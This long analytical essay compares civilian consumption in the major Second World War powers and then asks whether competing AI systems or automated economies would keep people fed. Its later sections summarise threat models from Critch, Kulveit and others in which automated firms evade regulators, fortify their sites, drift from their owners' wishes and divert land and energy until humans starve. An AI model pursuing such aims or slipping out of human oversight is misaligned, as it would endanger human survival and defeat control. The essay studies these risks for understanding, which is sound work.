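Through occupation, the Soviet Union lost people almost as fast as it lost output, so its output per person fell by only about 6 percent between 1940 and 1942. Civilian consumption per person fell mostly because the war effort took a larger share of that output.

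### The Soviet military share at two sets of prices

The Soviet military share changes so much with the choice of prices because weapons became cheaper during the war, while consumer goods cost six times as much in 1943 as in 1940, according to *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison 1993). If an economy produces 50 units of weapons and 50 of food, each priced at 1 ruble before the war, weapons make up half of its output at prewar prices. At wartime prices of 0.6 rubles for weapons and 6 rubles for food, they are worth 30 rubles out of 330, or 9 percent.

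The effect on the real figures was smaller because the army also needed food and clothing. The table shows calculations by the office of B. Sukharevskii, who was responsible for national economic balances at the Soviet planning commission.

| Billion rubles | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, current prices | 70 | 98 | 125 | 146 |
| Defence, 1940 prices | 70 | 98 | 128 | 147 |
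| National income, current prices | 368 | 350 | 329 | 416 |
| National income, 1940 prices | 368 | 335 | 224 | 252 |
| Defence share, current prices | 19% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Defence share, 1940 prices | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

Defence spending was almost the same at both sets of prices because cheaper weapons offset more expensive supplies. The gap comes from national income, which, at current prices, was higher in 1943 than before the invasion, although its volume had fallen by almost a third.

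Harrison considers both shares useful. The share at prewar prices measures how far production had moved from civilian goods to war, while the share at current prices reflects how scarce food had become, which limited further mobilization.

The estimates depend on definitions as much as on prices. For 1942 Soviet officials also calculated a share of 15 percent, which excluded soldiers' food and clothing, and one of 43 percent, which included them. Harrison's own estimates for that year are higher than any of the official ones. He thinks the official underestimates were dangerous, because leaders who underestimate the burden may demand still more from exhausted people.

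For the United States, the choice of prices hardly affects the military share of output, which in 1944 was 42 percent at current prices, 40 percent at 1939 prices and 45 percent at 1958 prices. The choice matters much more for output growth. Between 1939 and 1944, output grew by 52 percent according to the War Production Board, by 72 percent in an official series published in 1975 and by 93 percent in one published in 1990. Simon Kuznets, who thought the official statisticians had allowed too little for inflation, put growth at only 36 percent, partly because he left out soldiers' pay and upkeep.

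### Did American consumption rise?

Official accounts show that American consumption rose in every year of the war except 1942. But the economist Robert Higgs argued in 1992 that consumption per person fell after 1941 and that real prosperity did not return until the war ended.

Higgs divided household spending per head in current dollars by a price index that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had constructed to allow for price controls. Friedman and Schwartz had found that official price figures were too low by 3.7 percent in 1943, 7.7 percent in 1944 and 8.9 percent in 1945.

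| 1939 = 100 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumption, official | 105 | 112 | 109 | 112 | 116 | 124 | 137 |
| Consumption per head, Higgs | 104 | 109 | 104 | 102 | 102 | 107 | 126 |
| Output without military spending, Higgs | 109 | 119 | 108 | 102 | 105 | 114 | 145 |

On these figures, consumption per head fell by 6 percent between 1941 and 1943 and was still slightly below its 1941 level in 1945. Higgs thought the true loss was larger. The Friedman and Schwartz index covers munitions, whose prices rose less than those of consumer goods. It also doesn't account for the shortage of cars, the crowded housing near war plants or the time people spent looking for things to buy. Americans also worked longer hours for what they got, as the average week in manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944.

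Higgs also objected to counting weapons as part of final output. He compared military spending to maintenance, which may be necessary but does not itself make anyone better off. Output excluding military spending fell by 14 percent between 1941 and 1943, then rose by 27 percent in 1946, when the official figures show a slump. The economist J. R. Vernon replied in 1994 that war goods were real output, needed for "preserving the nation, its institutions, and its social fabric". An objection on the blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2012) was that Vernon's reply does not answer Higgs, who regards war spending as the government using up capital, whatever its purpose.

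For living standards, the argument over how to classify military output matters less than the one about prices, because households cannot consume weapons under either classification. Higgs is right that total output is a poor guide to civilian welfare in these years. Barro and Ursúa found that American output per head fell by 16 percent as the country demobilized, with no crisis in consumption.

Physical quantities are the best evidence against Higgs's view of consumption because they need no price index. Mason uses Rockoff's research in *Guns and Ice Cream* to show that civilians bought about 5 percent more shoes a year in 1942–44 than in 1941. Meat consumption rose from 142 pounds per person in 1940 to 154 pounds in 1944. People ate less butter but more ice cream. These examples do not account for any change in the quality of the shoes, and they omit goods that were no longer available.

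Goods may be rationed because demand has risen, even if supplies have not fallen. Total American wages and salaries rose by 170 percent between 1940 and 1944, so people wanted to buy far more than before at controlled prices. At its peak, rationing covered only slightly more than 20 percent of the consumer price index by prewar value, according to *World War II* (2009), a chapter on American price controls.

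The historian Harold Vatter raised another objection, which Higgs himself reported. The number of civilians fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944, and if Higgs's total for consumption is divided by civilians alone, rather than by the whole population, the fall between those years disappears. This calculation overcorrects, because soldiers did some of the spending. Higgs also found it unsettling to credit civilians with a gain that came from conscripting millions of other consumers.

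Much of the dispute depends on the starting year. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, found that idle resources contributed a lot to mobilization before the United States entered the war but relatively little afterwards. Consumption could therefore rise until 1941 and then stall. Even Higgs's lowest wartime figure is 2 percent above 1939, and he accepted that civilians were probably better off on average than in the 1930s. Mason, using official figures, reports that consumption per head rose 5 percent from 1940 to 1944, while Higgs's series shows a 2 percent fall.

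The average American probably consumed about as much in 1944 as in 1940 or 1941, but had less choice and worked longer hours. Most people may have done better than the average, because the richest tenth's share of income fell from 45 percent in 1940 to 33 percent in 1945.

A similar debate continues about Canada. *The myth of wartime prosperity* (Geloso and Pender, 2023) applies Higgs's approach there, using a new price index for the Second World War. In *A Small Price to Pay*, the historian Graham Broad argues that Canadians suffered little material hardship and points to rising retail sales. Sales in dollars can rise because prices rise, so the new price index is a fair test of his claim.

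### What bodies record

Body measurements and mortality data can show the effects of hunger without relying on prices, so they avoid most of the errors in the accounts, but each has its own gaps.

| | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption in national accounts | Food, clothing, fuel, furniture and travel | Who got the goods, their quality, and unrecorded trade |
| Birth weight | The mother's diet and health, mainly in late pregnancy | Everyone except mothers and babies |
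| Children's height | Food, illness and hard work over several years | Adults, and children who died |
| Death rates | Hunger and disease severe enough to kill | Hunger that people survive |

British consumption fell by about a sixth, but infants were no more likely to die in 1945 than in 1939. The British had mostly given up goods that were not essential to health. In Japan, where the food supply failed, the war left boys about 3 centimetres shorter than expected. Neither infant mortality nor height can be converted into a percentage of consumption, and children may grow to a normal height even when their family is cold and its clothes are worn out.

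Body measurements can also show who went short, as they did for working-class children in Germany in 1918. A national average would have hidden the difference between these children and richer ones.

Deaths can make a population look healthier. In a group of ten children averaging 130 centimetres in height, the deaths of the two shortest, both 120 centimetres, would raise the average to 132.5 although nobody had grown. The Soviet death rate fell after 1942 partly for a similar reason. Epidemics and new drugs also change death rates without any change in diet.

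National accounts and bodily measures work best together. When the accounts show that a country's consumption fell by a fifth, bodily measures can show whether its poorest people had less to eat.

### People outside the national averages

The fall of about a sixth in British consumption is for the 47.5 million people in the United Kingdom. By Harrison's count, another 454 million lived in British colonies. Japan had 72 million people at home and 60 million in its colonies. In India, average consumption fell by 13 percent, according to Barro and Ursúa, but that average includes Bengal, where a famine in 1943 killed between two and three million people.

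Consumption per head fell much more in the occupied countries of western Europe than in Britain, and more than it had in Germany by 1943. It fell by 58 percent in France, 54 percent in the Netherlands and 53 percent in Belgium. Output per head in France fell less, by 41 percent, and German seizures help explain the difference. Consumption fell by 64 percent in Greece, 68 percent in Taiwan and 39 percent in Korea.

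Consumption data are often missing for the worst cases. No figures exist for Malaya, Singapore or the Philippines during the Japanese occupation, and the Indonesian series begins only in 1960. Barro and Ursúa exclude countries with such gaps from their main analysis because the missing years almost certainly contain crises, and using only the remaining years would make disasters look rarer than they were. They also omit Russia, for which they had not yet assembled enough data.

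### Comparing the five powers

The table gives the main estimates for the five powers. Military shares and output come mostly from Harrison's later work. The table compares output in the year the military share peaked with output in 1939, or 1940 for the Soviet Union. Where it gives a range for consumption, the estimates use different prices or count soldiers differently.

| | Peak military share | Change in output | Change in consumption per head | Lowest average calories a day | Reliability |
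|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% (1943–44) | +72% | +5% to −2% (1940–44) | Above needs (1943) | Good for quantities, disputed for prices |
| Britain | 55% (1943) | +26% | −13 to −18% (1938–43) | 2,680 available (early 1941) | Good |
| Germany | 70% (1943) | +11% | −11 to −20% (1939–43); −41% by 1945 | 1,412 in rations (1945/46) | Fair to 1943, poor afterwards |
| Soviet Union | 61% (1942–43) | −34% | −30 to −40% (1940 to 1942–43) | No reliable average | Fair for output, poor for consumption |
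| Japan | 76% (1944), or 52% | +3% | −30% to nearly −50% (1940–44); −64% by 1945 | 1,680 available (summer 1945) | Poor |

The calorie figures are not strictly comparable, because Germans ate more than their rations, while the British ate somewhat less than the food available. The falls in consumption by 1945 come from Barro and Ursúa, who measure them from each country's prewar peak.

A high military share of output did not reliably mean a large loss for civilians. Germany's share was higher than the Soviet Union's, but Soviet civilians lost roughly twice as much as German civilians, or more. Americans gave up a larger share of their output than the British did, but lost hardly any consumption.

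The change in available resources, meaning output plus net imports, fits these comparisons better. Resources shrank by about 30 percent in the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1942 and grew by more than 60 percent in the United States between 1939 and 1944. They grew by a little over a quarter in both Germany and Britain between 1939 and 1943, as imports and plunder made up for Germany's slower output growth. Consumption also fell by similar amounts in these two countries, although Germany's military share was 15 percentage points higher. Part of Germany's loss came before 1939, however, which weakens this last comparison.

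*Macroeconomic Disasters and Consumption Smoothing*, a study of 16 industrial economies since 1870, also suggests that resources matter, because it found that consumption follows income more closely in wars, pandemics and depressions than in normal times.

Japan is the main exception. Its output was slightly higher in 1944 than in 1939, but its consumption per head had fallen about as much as the Soviet Union's. The growing military share of output explains Japan's loss better than any change in total output.

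The two explanations are also hard to separate. Kazenkov and colleagues argue that in the First World War, falling output raised the military share because governments diverted more resources to armies that were running short. Germany in the Second World War does not fit this pattern, since its military share and output both rose.

Five cases are too few to show whether a country's military share predicts how much its civilians lost. Barro and Ursúa list 23 countries where consumption fell by at least 10 percent during the Second World War, but many of them were neutral or occupied, so their military shares would mean something different. Among the five powers, one disputed number can change the answer. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated Japan's military share in 1944 at 52 percent, which is lower than Britain's peak. If that estimate is right, Japan is one more case in which the military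 share fails to predict civilian losses.

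## Whether rival AI systems would need to keep people fed

Every government in the two world wars needed its people to make shells, grow grain and serve in the army, so even as it cut their consumption, it could not let most of them become too hungry. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers worry that this limit could disappear. In an automated economy, AI systems and robots would do the work that people now do. If these systems, or states and companies run by them, competed hard enough, they might divert the land and energy that people need to live to the competition, since letting people starve would not weaken them.

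### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several ways humanity could die out without any single person, company or machine being responsible. Its main story, the "production web", begins with ordinary business software.

Companies start selling AI assistants that advise managers on raising profits. The assistants work so well that managers let them run the staff directly, and some companies even automate the chief executive's job. Other companies follow because those that hold back fall behind. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, by now mostly automated, then trade more and more with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this network needs nothing from outside, and within a few years most of its firms have no human workers.

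For a long time people live very well. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators have no records to check. Courts can do little because competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, who are getting more for less. By the time people realise that the firms' aims do not include human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended sites. The machines do not need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, so these gradually run out.

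In a faster version, automated organisations build free homes and robot-run farms that feed much of humanity, which makes people reluctant to oppose them. Three later divide up the Earth and cover it with factories, and each fortifies its own sector in case of war with the others. The organisations feed people only while people might still stop them. German workers had similar protection in 1942, when their anger over ration cuts worried the government.

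Critch also changes who automates first, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and the stricter countries relax theirs. Critch concludes that the danger comes from the pressure to compete, and that reforming one company would do little because another would take its place.

The story depends heavily on competitive pressure. One admiring reader of the post objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. This is a good objection to a story about trade, but it is weaker in a war, where a state that falls behind may not survive. Under that threat, the Soviet government let civilian consumption fall below the replacement minimum in 1942.

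### States that can do without their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by AI. It contends that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. If machines took over these roles, those reasons would weaken. A government might see the danger and still automate, for fear of falling behind its rivals.

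Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain well off but gradually lose influence. In the worse outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A hectare of farmland yields 5 tonnes of grain a year and rents for $300. A company that wants the land for solar panels to power its computers offers $3,000. A farmer can match the offer only by charging $540 more per tonne, which adds $135 a year to the food bill of someone who eats 250 kilograms of grain. People with wages could probably pay, but people whose work nobody wants to buy might not. Russian townspeople had a similar problem in 1916, when they had too little to offer in exchange for grain.

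In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument from the history of oil states. They think powerful actors look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes much less, and many such governments neglect their people. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a stronger effect from AI, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices. They also doubt that governments would pay everyone a basic income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund one could fall behind countries that did not.

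Drago and Laine's examples suggest that money is only part of the explanation. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per head, slightly above $8,000, and each had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Following two political scientists, Drago and Laine attribute the generosity of Oman's rulers largely to fear of revolt. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

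### Five wartime protections

Civilians' most obvious protection was their labour. Germany fed Soviet workers better from 1943 because it was short of labour. This reason for feeding people would disappear if machines did all the work, and for many people it would disappear earlier. Drago and Laine point out that human wages, unlike the cost of machines, have a biological minimum because workers have to eat. Once a machine can do a job for less than the cost of a worker's food, an employer who cares only about output has no reason to feed the worker. Labour was an unreliable protection even in wartime, when the SS murdered skilled Jewish workers whom the army wanted to keep.

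Governments also needed soldiers, who had less reason to fight if their children were starving. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues note that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits them. If machines did the fighting, neither limit would apply.

It is less clear whether rulers would still need people's consent. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that governments may be able to identify and destroy dissenters easily. A commenter replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby, so rulers would still need people to accept them.

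The German occupation of Soviet territory is a warning about that exception. German officials accepted mass starvation there, and many townspeople survived partly because the army had too few soldiers to stop them from going to the villages for food. Machines might be able to watch every road. People could still sabotage power lines and data centres, so rulers would probably still need some consent for a time, though those prepared to kill on a large scale would need it least.

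Taxes probably protected civilians less than the other four did. Britain raised income tax largely to hold down spending. The war effort needed households to work and to spend less. A state with an automated economy could tax AI companies or own the machines itself. Its citizens would then lose the bargaining power that taxpayers have in peacetime, just as citizens of many oil states have lost it.

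Finally, some leaders fed people because they valued them. Britain, for example, gave disabled children extra milk, which did nothing for the war effort. This protection doesn't depend on people being useful or dangerous, so it could survive full automation if the people or AI systems in charge still cared about human lives. But it covers only the people those leaders value. The German government gave retired Germans a normal ration while its asylums starved psychiatric patients.

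### How much AI still needs people in late 2026

For now, rival AI systems would depend on people for almost all physical work. The world has more than three billion workers and, according to Euronews, five million factory robots (*Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026). Most of those robots repeat a few fixed movements and cannot repair a power line, harvest a mixed field or rebuild a bombed road.

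Humanoid robots could in principle do such jobs, because they can use tools and buildings made for people. *The global humanoid robot index*, from the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, cites estimates that manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the latest growth. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments have quadrupled this year, but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. People are still faster in car factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) cites experts who warn that humanoids may not bring the efficiency their supporters promise.

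This dependence may not last long. If robot shipments kept quadrupling every year, they would pass 10 million a year in 2030. Few products grow that fast for that long, though, and the robots shipped would not necessarily be useful. AI has also advanced much faster in office work than in manual work, so being needed may protect electricians and miners for longer than it protects accountants.

### Would owners spend on people?

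In the comments under Critch's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why the firms' owners end up with nothing. Suppose every machine in a company is aligned, meaning it reliably does what the owners want. Competition would still push the company to automate and reinvest most of its profits, but the owners could spend the proceeds as they liked. If food became scarce, their machines would work as hard to secure it as they did to secure electricity, and an aligned chief executive would have warned the board long before then.

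Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. Rival companies drop these checks to move faster, so the board does too, even though the machine may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each board wants the others to slow down, but they fail to reach a deal. Christiano answered that a machine that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. On this view, the main remedy is better alignment, but Critch thought more research on bargaining between rivals would do more good.

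They also disagreed about how much a competitor would lose by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy that reinvests 99 percent of its income on average and one owner who reinvests 95 percent. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is only about a third. Critch accepted that, in the long run, a competitor would lose little by supporting people, but he feared that those who cared only about power would gain the lead early and that others would then copy or invest in them.

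Christiano's argument is strong where owners control their machines and the competition is peaceful. An advantage of a few percent matters more in a war, where the stronger side may destroy the other in the short run. Nobody can yet guarantee that an advanced AI system is aligned. Even perfect alignment protects only the people the machines serve. If a few thousand people owned all the machines, the machines could faithfully carry out the owners' wishes while everyone else went hungry.

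### Law, votes and agreements

People who own no machines might still have legal rights. Pensioners produce little, but they can live on pensions and savings because the law entitles them to the money and they can vote for politicians who uphold the law. Drago and Laine cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively strong democracies did not. A country that guaranteed everyone a share of the income before it automated might do as well as Norway has with its oil.

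In wartime, legal rights protected some people much better than others. British families could generally buy their rations throughout the war, but Germany used occupation payments to give its seizure of French goods a legal form. Postwar currency reforms wiped out most of the savings of West Germans and Soviet farm families. These cases suggest that property rights are weakest for people who cannot defend them. Kulveit and colleagues are similarly concerned that if a government fed everyone from taxes on AI profits, citizens would depend entirely on a state that no longer needed them.

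Rivals could also agree to leave people enough to live on. If two powers with resources of 100 each spend 5 on feeding people, they are still equal, at 95 each. If one cheats, it has 100 and the other has 95. The agreement would take few resources, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

Another commenter under Critch's post argued that a few large powers could make such agreements because they control much of the world economy, can coerce companies on their territory, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. The commenter added that aligned AI advisers would warn these powers' leaders of a coming catastrophe. Critch was less optimistic. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, within this century, competing cultures would each give up control over their technology until humanity died out.

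The world wars provide only limited evidence that such agreements work. Red Cross parcels reached British prisoners in Germany, probably in part because Britain held German prisoners and could retaliate. No similar bargain protected the food supply of German civilians during the blockade of the First World War, or of Leningrad in the Second. Such a bargain works when each side holds people the other values, so it would not restrain two AI systems that valued nobody.

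### A rivalry without precedent

However much of their output they spent on weapons, the governments that fought the two world wars were all trying to preserve or enlarge a country for some group of people to live in. Even the officials behind the Hunger Plan wanted grain to feed Germans. An AI system might have no such aim, or it might value human lives more consistently than any wartime government did. The wartime record does not show which is more likely, because an AI system's aims depend on how people build and train it.

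There has never been a rivalry between powers that had no need of people. The closest examples are groups that a government considered useless, such as the residents of the northern Soviet cities in the German plans of May 1941. These examples show that officials can decide to let people starve when they see no use for them. But those officials also despised these people and wanted their food for others, so it is impossible to say how much of the starvation lack of need alone would have caused.

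The wars were also short, and governments could sustain civilians for a few years by using up stocks and letting houses and machines wear out. A contest between AI systems might last for decades, so even a slow loss of farmland or water could become fatal. It might also end within days, before food ran short.

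## Whether economic growth would protect human consumption in an AI rivalry

Rivals that don't need people might still leave them enough to live on if the economy grew fast enough. American output grew so much during the Second World War that household consumption fell little or not at all, even though the war took more than two fifths of output. An automated economy might grow far faster, but the rivals might also take a far larger share of its output.

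### How much growth would offset the rivals' share

Suppose people consume 70 percent of output before the rivalry, about the share of American spending that consumers do today, and that output then grows g-fold. If rivals take a share s of the larger output and people consume the rest, consumption is (1 − s) × g. It stays at its old level when

**s = 1 − 0.7/g**

If people initially consume 70 percent of output and output does not grow, the rivals can take 30 percent without reducing human consumption, but only by taking everything that used to go to government and investment. If output doubles, they can take 65 percent, and if it grows eightfold, about 91 percent. If they took 76 percent of a doubled output, matching the German and Soviet war efforts of 1943, people would be left with 48 percent of the original output instead of 70 percent, a cut of about 31 percent. Output would have to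 nearly triple before the rivals could take 76 percent without reducing human consumption.

Timing matters as much as the economy's final size, because a government can raise its share of the economy faster than anyone can build power stations. The table shows how long consumption would take to return to its old level if the rivals took their full share at once.

| Rivals' share | Consumption at first (old level = 100) | Years to recover if output doubles every year | If it doubles every 2 years | If it doubles every 4 years | If it grows 3% a year |
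|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 76% | 34 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 36 |
| 90% | 14 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11 | 66 |

A fall to 34 percent would be about as steep as Taiwan's during the Second World War. People in a rich country could survive it if everyone still got food, heating and a home, but not if the cuts fell mainly on the poor.

This arithmetic also assumes that any output can be used as either food or weapons. Growth protects people only if it includes more of what they need, and Soviet growth in 1943 mostly did not.

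### How fast an automated economy could grow

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. Davidson and Hadshar think this could double what workers produce, better management could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. They round the combined effect to a tenfold increase, which would let rivals take 93 percent of output without cutting consumption. The factors probably overlap, because well-run firms tend to employ the best workers, so tenfold may be too high.

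In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar expect it to double in about a year once robots can do all the work. One estimate uses American manufacturing, whose buildings and equipment are worth about twice the value it adds in a year, so factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better direction by AI might cut this to one year or less. In the last stage, microscopic machines might double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can. Davidson and Hadshar present these estimates as a rough note for discussion, and the last stage is by far the most speculative because it relies on analogies with animals.

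Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data to calculate how fast mines, factories and power stations could reproduce themselves if robots did all the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The data come from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

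In a simple example, an economy has buildings and machines worth 100 and each year makes goods worth 80 beyond the materials it uses up. Replacing worn-out machines takes 10 of this. If the economy continuously turns the other 70 into new capital, it doubles in about a year. If people consume half of the 70, doubling takes about two years.

The calculations appear in Binder's technical series from the same year, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. They assume that a robot costs $30,000 and that nobody invents anything beyond what is needed to replace human workers. If the economy reinvested everything and plants ran around the clock except for maintenance, output would double in less than 11 months. Costlier mining and energy, along with construction time, lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years, and a plausible level of consumption lengthens it further to 2.2 years.

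Today's economy could not start growing at that rate because it makes too few of the goods that such growth requires. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output but would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent. Binder therefore also modelled the transition, using 71 broader industries and a hypothetical planner who decides where to invest. Energy output is the best single measure of progress because every industry needs energy. In the model, it doubles in 4.1 to 4.3 years if plants keep their present hours and in 2.4 years if they run around the clock, not counting construction delays.

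The next table shows how many years the first doubling takes if plants run around the clock. "Saving" means the largest share of output that can go into new and replacement capital.

| Limit on saving | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 70% or more | 2.4 | about 4 | about 5.6 |

The second doubling comes sooner. With saving limited to 50 percent and a half-year delay, it takes only another 2.3 years.

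Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Binder argues that this amounts to predicting that AI will never do all the work. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold without more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. This argument holds as long as the freed workers can learn the remaining task and live where it must be done. Binder's figures are most useful as estimates of what full automation would make physically possible, since real investors would start late, make mistakes and compete for the same machine tools. The figures don't show when full automation might arrive.

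### What a rival could gain by cutting consumption

Binder required the model's planner to supply people with at least as much of everything as they get today. The model therefore shows that an automated economy could grow fast without impoverishing anyone, but not how much faster a rival could grow if it were willing to impoverish people.

One result seems to suggest that cutting consumption to save more would gain little, since saving more than about 70 percent of output brings no faster growth. Binder's explanation is that growth is by then limited by how fast the makers of machines and buildings can expand. But the rule protecting consumption also holds saving down. When consumption stays constant, saving passes 60 percent of output only around the second year and approaches 90 percent in the fourth. Raising the cap on saving from 70 to 90 percent therefore changes little before the first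 doubling, because actual saving has barely reached 70 percent.

Two other tests come closer. In one, Binder let the planner tear down existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts. Even with unrealistically little waste, energy doubled only a few months sooner at most. Much of the surplus capital was housing, which is little use for building factories, and most of the rest was making goods the planner still had to supply. In the other test, people could put off buying durable goods such as cars and furniture. This had a negligible effect because these goods make up less than 2 percent of consumption in Binder's tables. Neither test reduced people's supply of food, heat or electricity.

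Much of what people consume, such as haircuts, would be useless to a rival, but the energy they use could go to factories and computers instead. If households use a third of a country's electricity, cutting them off would immediately give its factories and computers 50 percent more. If total output takes four years to double, growth would need more than a year and a half to provide as much. After the economy had grown eightfold, with household use unchanged, cutting households off would add only about 4 percent.

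Governments would be most tempted to cut civilian consumption in the first years, before growth had made people's needs small relative to output. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of how much reinvestment could matter later on. Two countries start equal, and each could grow at 80 percent a year if it reinvested everything, but one does so and the other reinvests only half. After two years the first produces more than twice as much as the second. But a country could close most of such a gap by giving up luxuries, long before it had to take anyone's food.

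### Land, energy and transport

The supply of some things people need may grow more slowly than the supply of machines. Minerals are a smaller problem than oil, because mining is only about 1 percent of American output, so even much higher costs would slow growth little. Binder estimates that people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that building four times today's stock of capital would use most of the rest. Farmers need diesel for tractors and lorries, so they would have to compete for the remaining oil or switch to electric machines.

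Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth without stopping it. If plants ran around the clock and everything were reinvested, the economy would double in 0.9 years on fossil fuels at present costs, 1.4 years on nuclear power and 1.5 years on solar panels with batteries. The nuclear and solar figures use the lower costs that forecasters expect by 2030.

Binder's calculations do not account for limits on land. Americans use about 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a hectare of solar panels yields 1 gigawatt-hour a year, generating that much would take about 4 million hectares, less than 3 percent of the area of American cropland. If electricity use doubled five times, it would take more than 130 million hectares, over four fifths of that area. The panels would not have to displace crops, since builders could use deserts and roofs first and nuclear plants need much less land. But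 if electricity use doubled every two years, competition with crops for land would become a concern within a decade.

Fresh water is harder to assess because supplies are local. A coastal city with cheap energy can remove the salt from seawater, but a farm far inland that shares a river with power stations and chip factories may have no other source.

Goods also have to reach the people who need them. Electricity can be stranded, as rice was when Japan could not ship it home from the territory it had conquered. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled the Texas grid with 371 announced data centres, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030 on top of existing summer demand of 35 to 85 gigawatts. Without new power plants or lines, the shortfall in each of five simulated summers equalled 10 to 13 percent of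 the electricity delivered.

In the study, the shortfall in electricity depended heavily on where demand was added. Adding 5 gigawatts in Houston left about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unserved over the summer, while adding the same amount at Childress, in north Texas, left 18,700 gigawatt-hours unserved. Building only power plants and batteries for all the announced data centres would cost $16.7 billion a year on average, compared with $4.5 billion if companies could also build transmission lines. Gas plants beside the data centres would do about as well as the lines.

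Power lines take time to build. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which covers American counties from 2010 to 2024, finds a lag in grid construction three years after the first data centres arrive. An economy that doubled every year would grow eightfold in three years, so robots would have to build lines much faster than people do now to keep up.

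Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might find factory jobs for a while. Households without such jobs would face higher prices before they benefited from any of the abundance.

### Wages when machines can do everything

People can benefit from growth only if they have a claim on what the economy produces, and for most people that claim is a wage. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025, National Bureau of Economic Research) concludes that wages would stay above zero in an economy with AGI, but labour's share of total income would fall towards zero.

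The reasoning starts from the cost of a machine replacement. If computers can do any job, a worker is worth the computing power that employers save by hiring a person. Computing power always has other uses, so this value never reaches zero. Restrepo shows that output eventually becomes proportional to the sum of two quantities:

**output = A × (Q + H)**

In the version of the model where computers can do every job and growth depends on all of those jobs, labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). Q is the economy's computing power, and H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers. A is the output from one unit of computing.

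If Q and H are both 100, workers earn half of all income. If computing power then grows to 9,900, output is 50 times as large, but wages buy the same amount as before and fall to 1 percent of income. In the break-even formula, consumption can grow with output. But people who live only on wages would get none of this growth, however small a share the rivals took.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Any group of workers could separate from the machines and produce as they did before, so competing employers would have to pay workers as a whole at least what they could earn that way. Some workers could still lose heavily. If better software, rather than more computing power, determines how fast automation proceeds, wages in an occupation drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that still required people.

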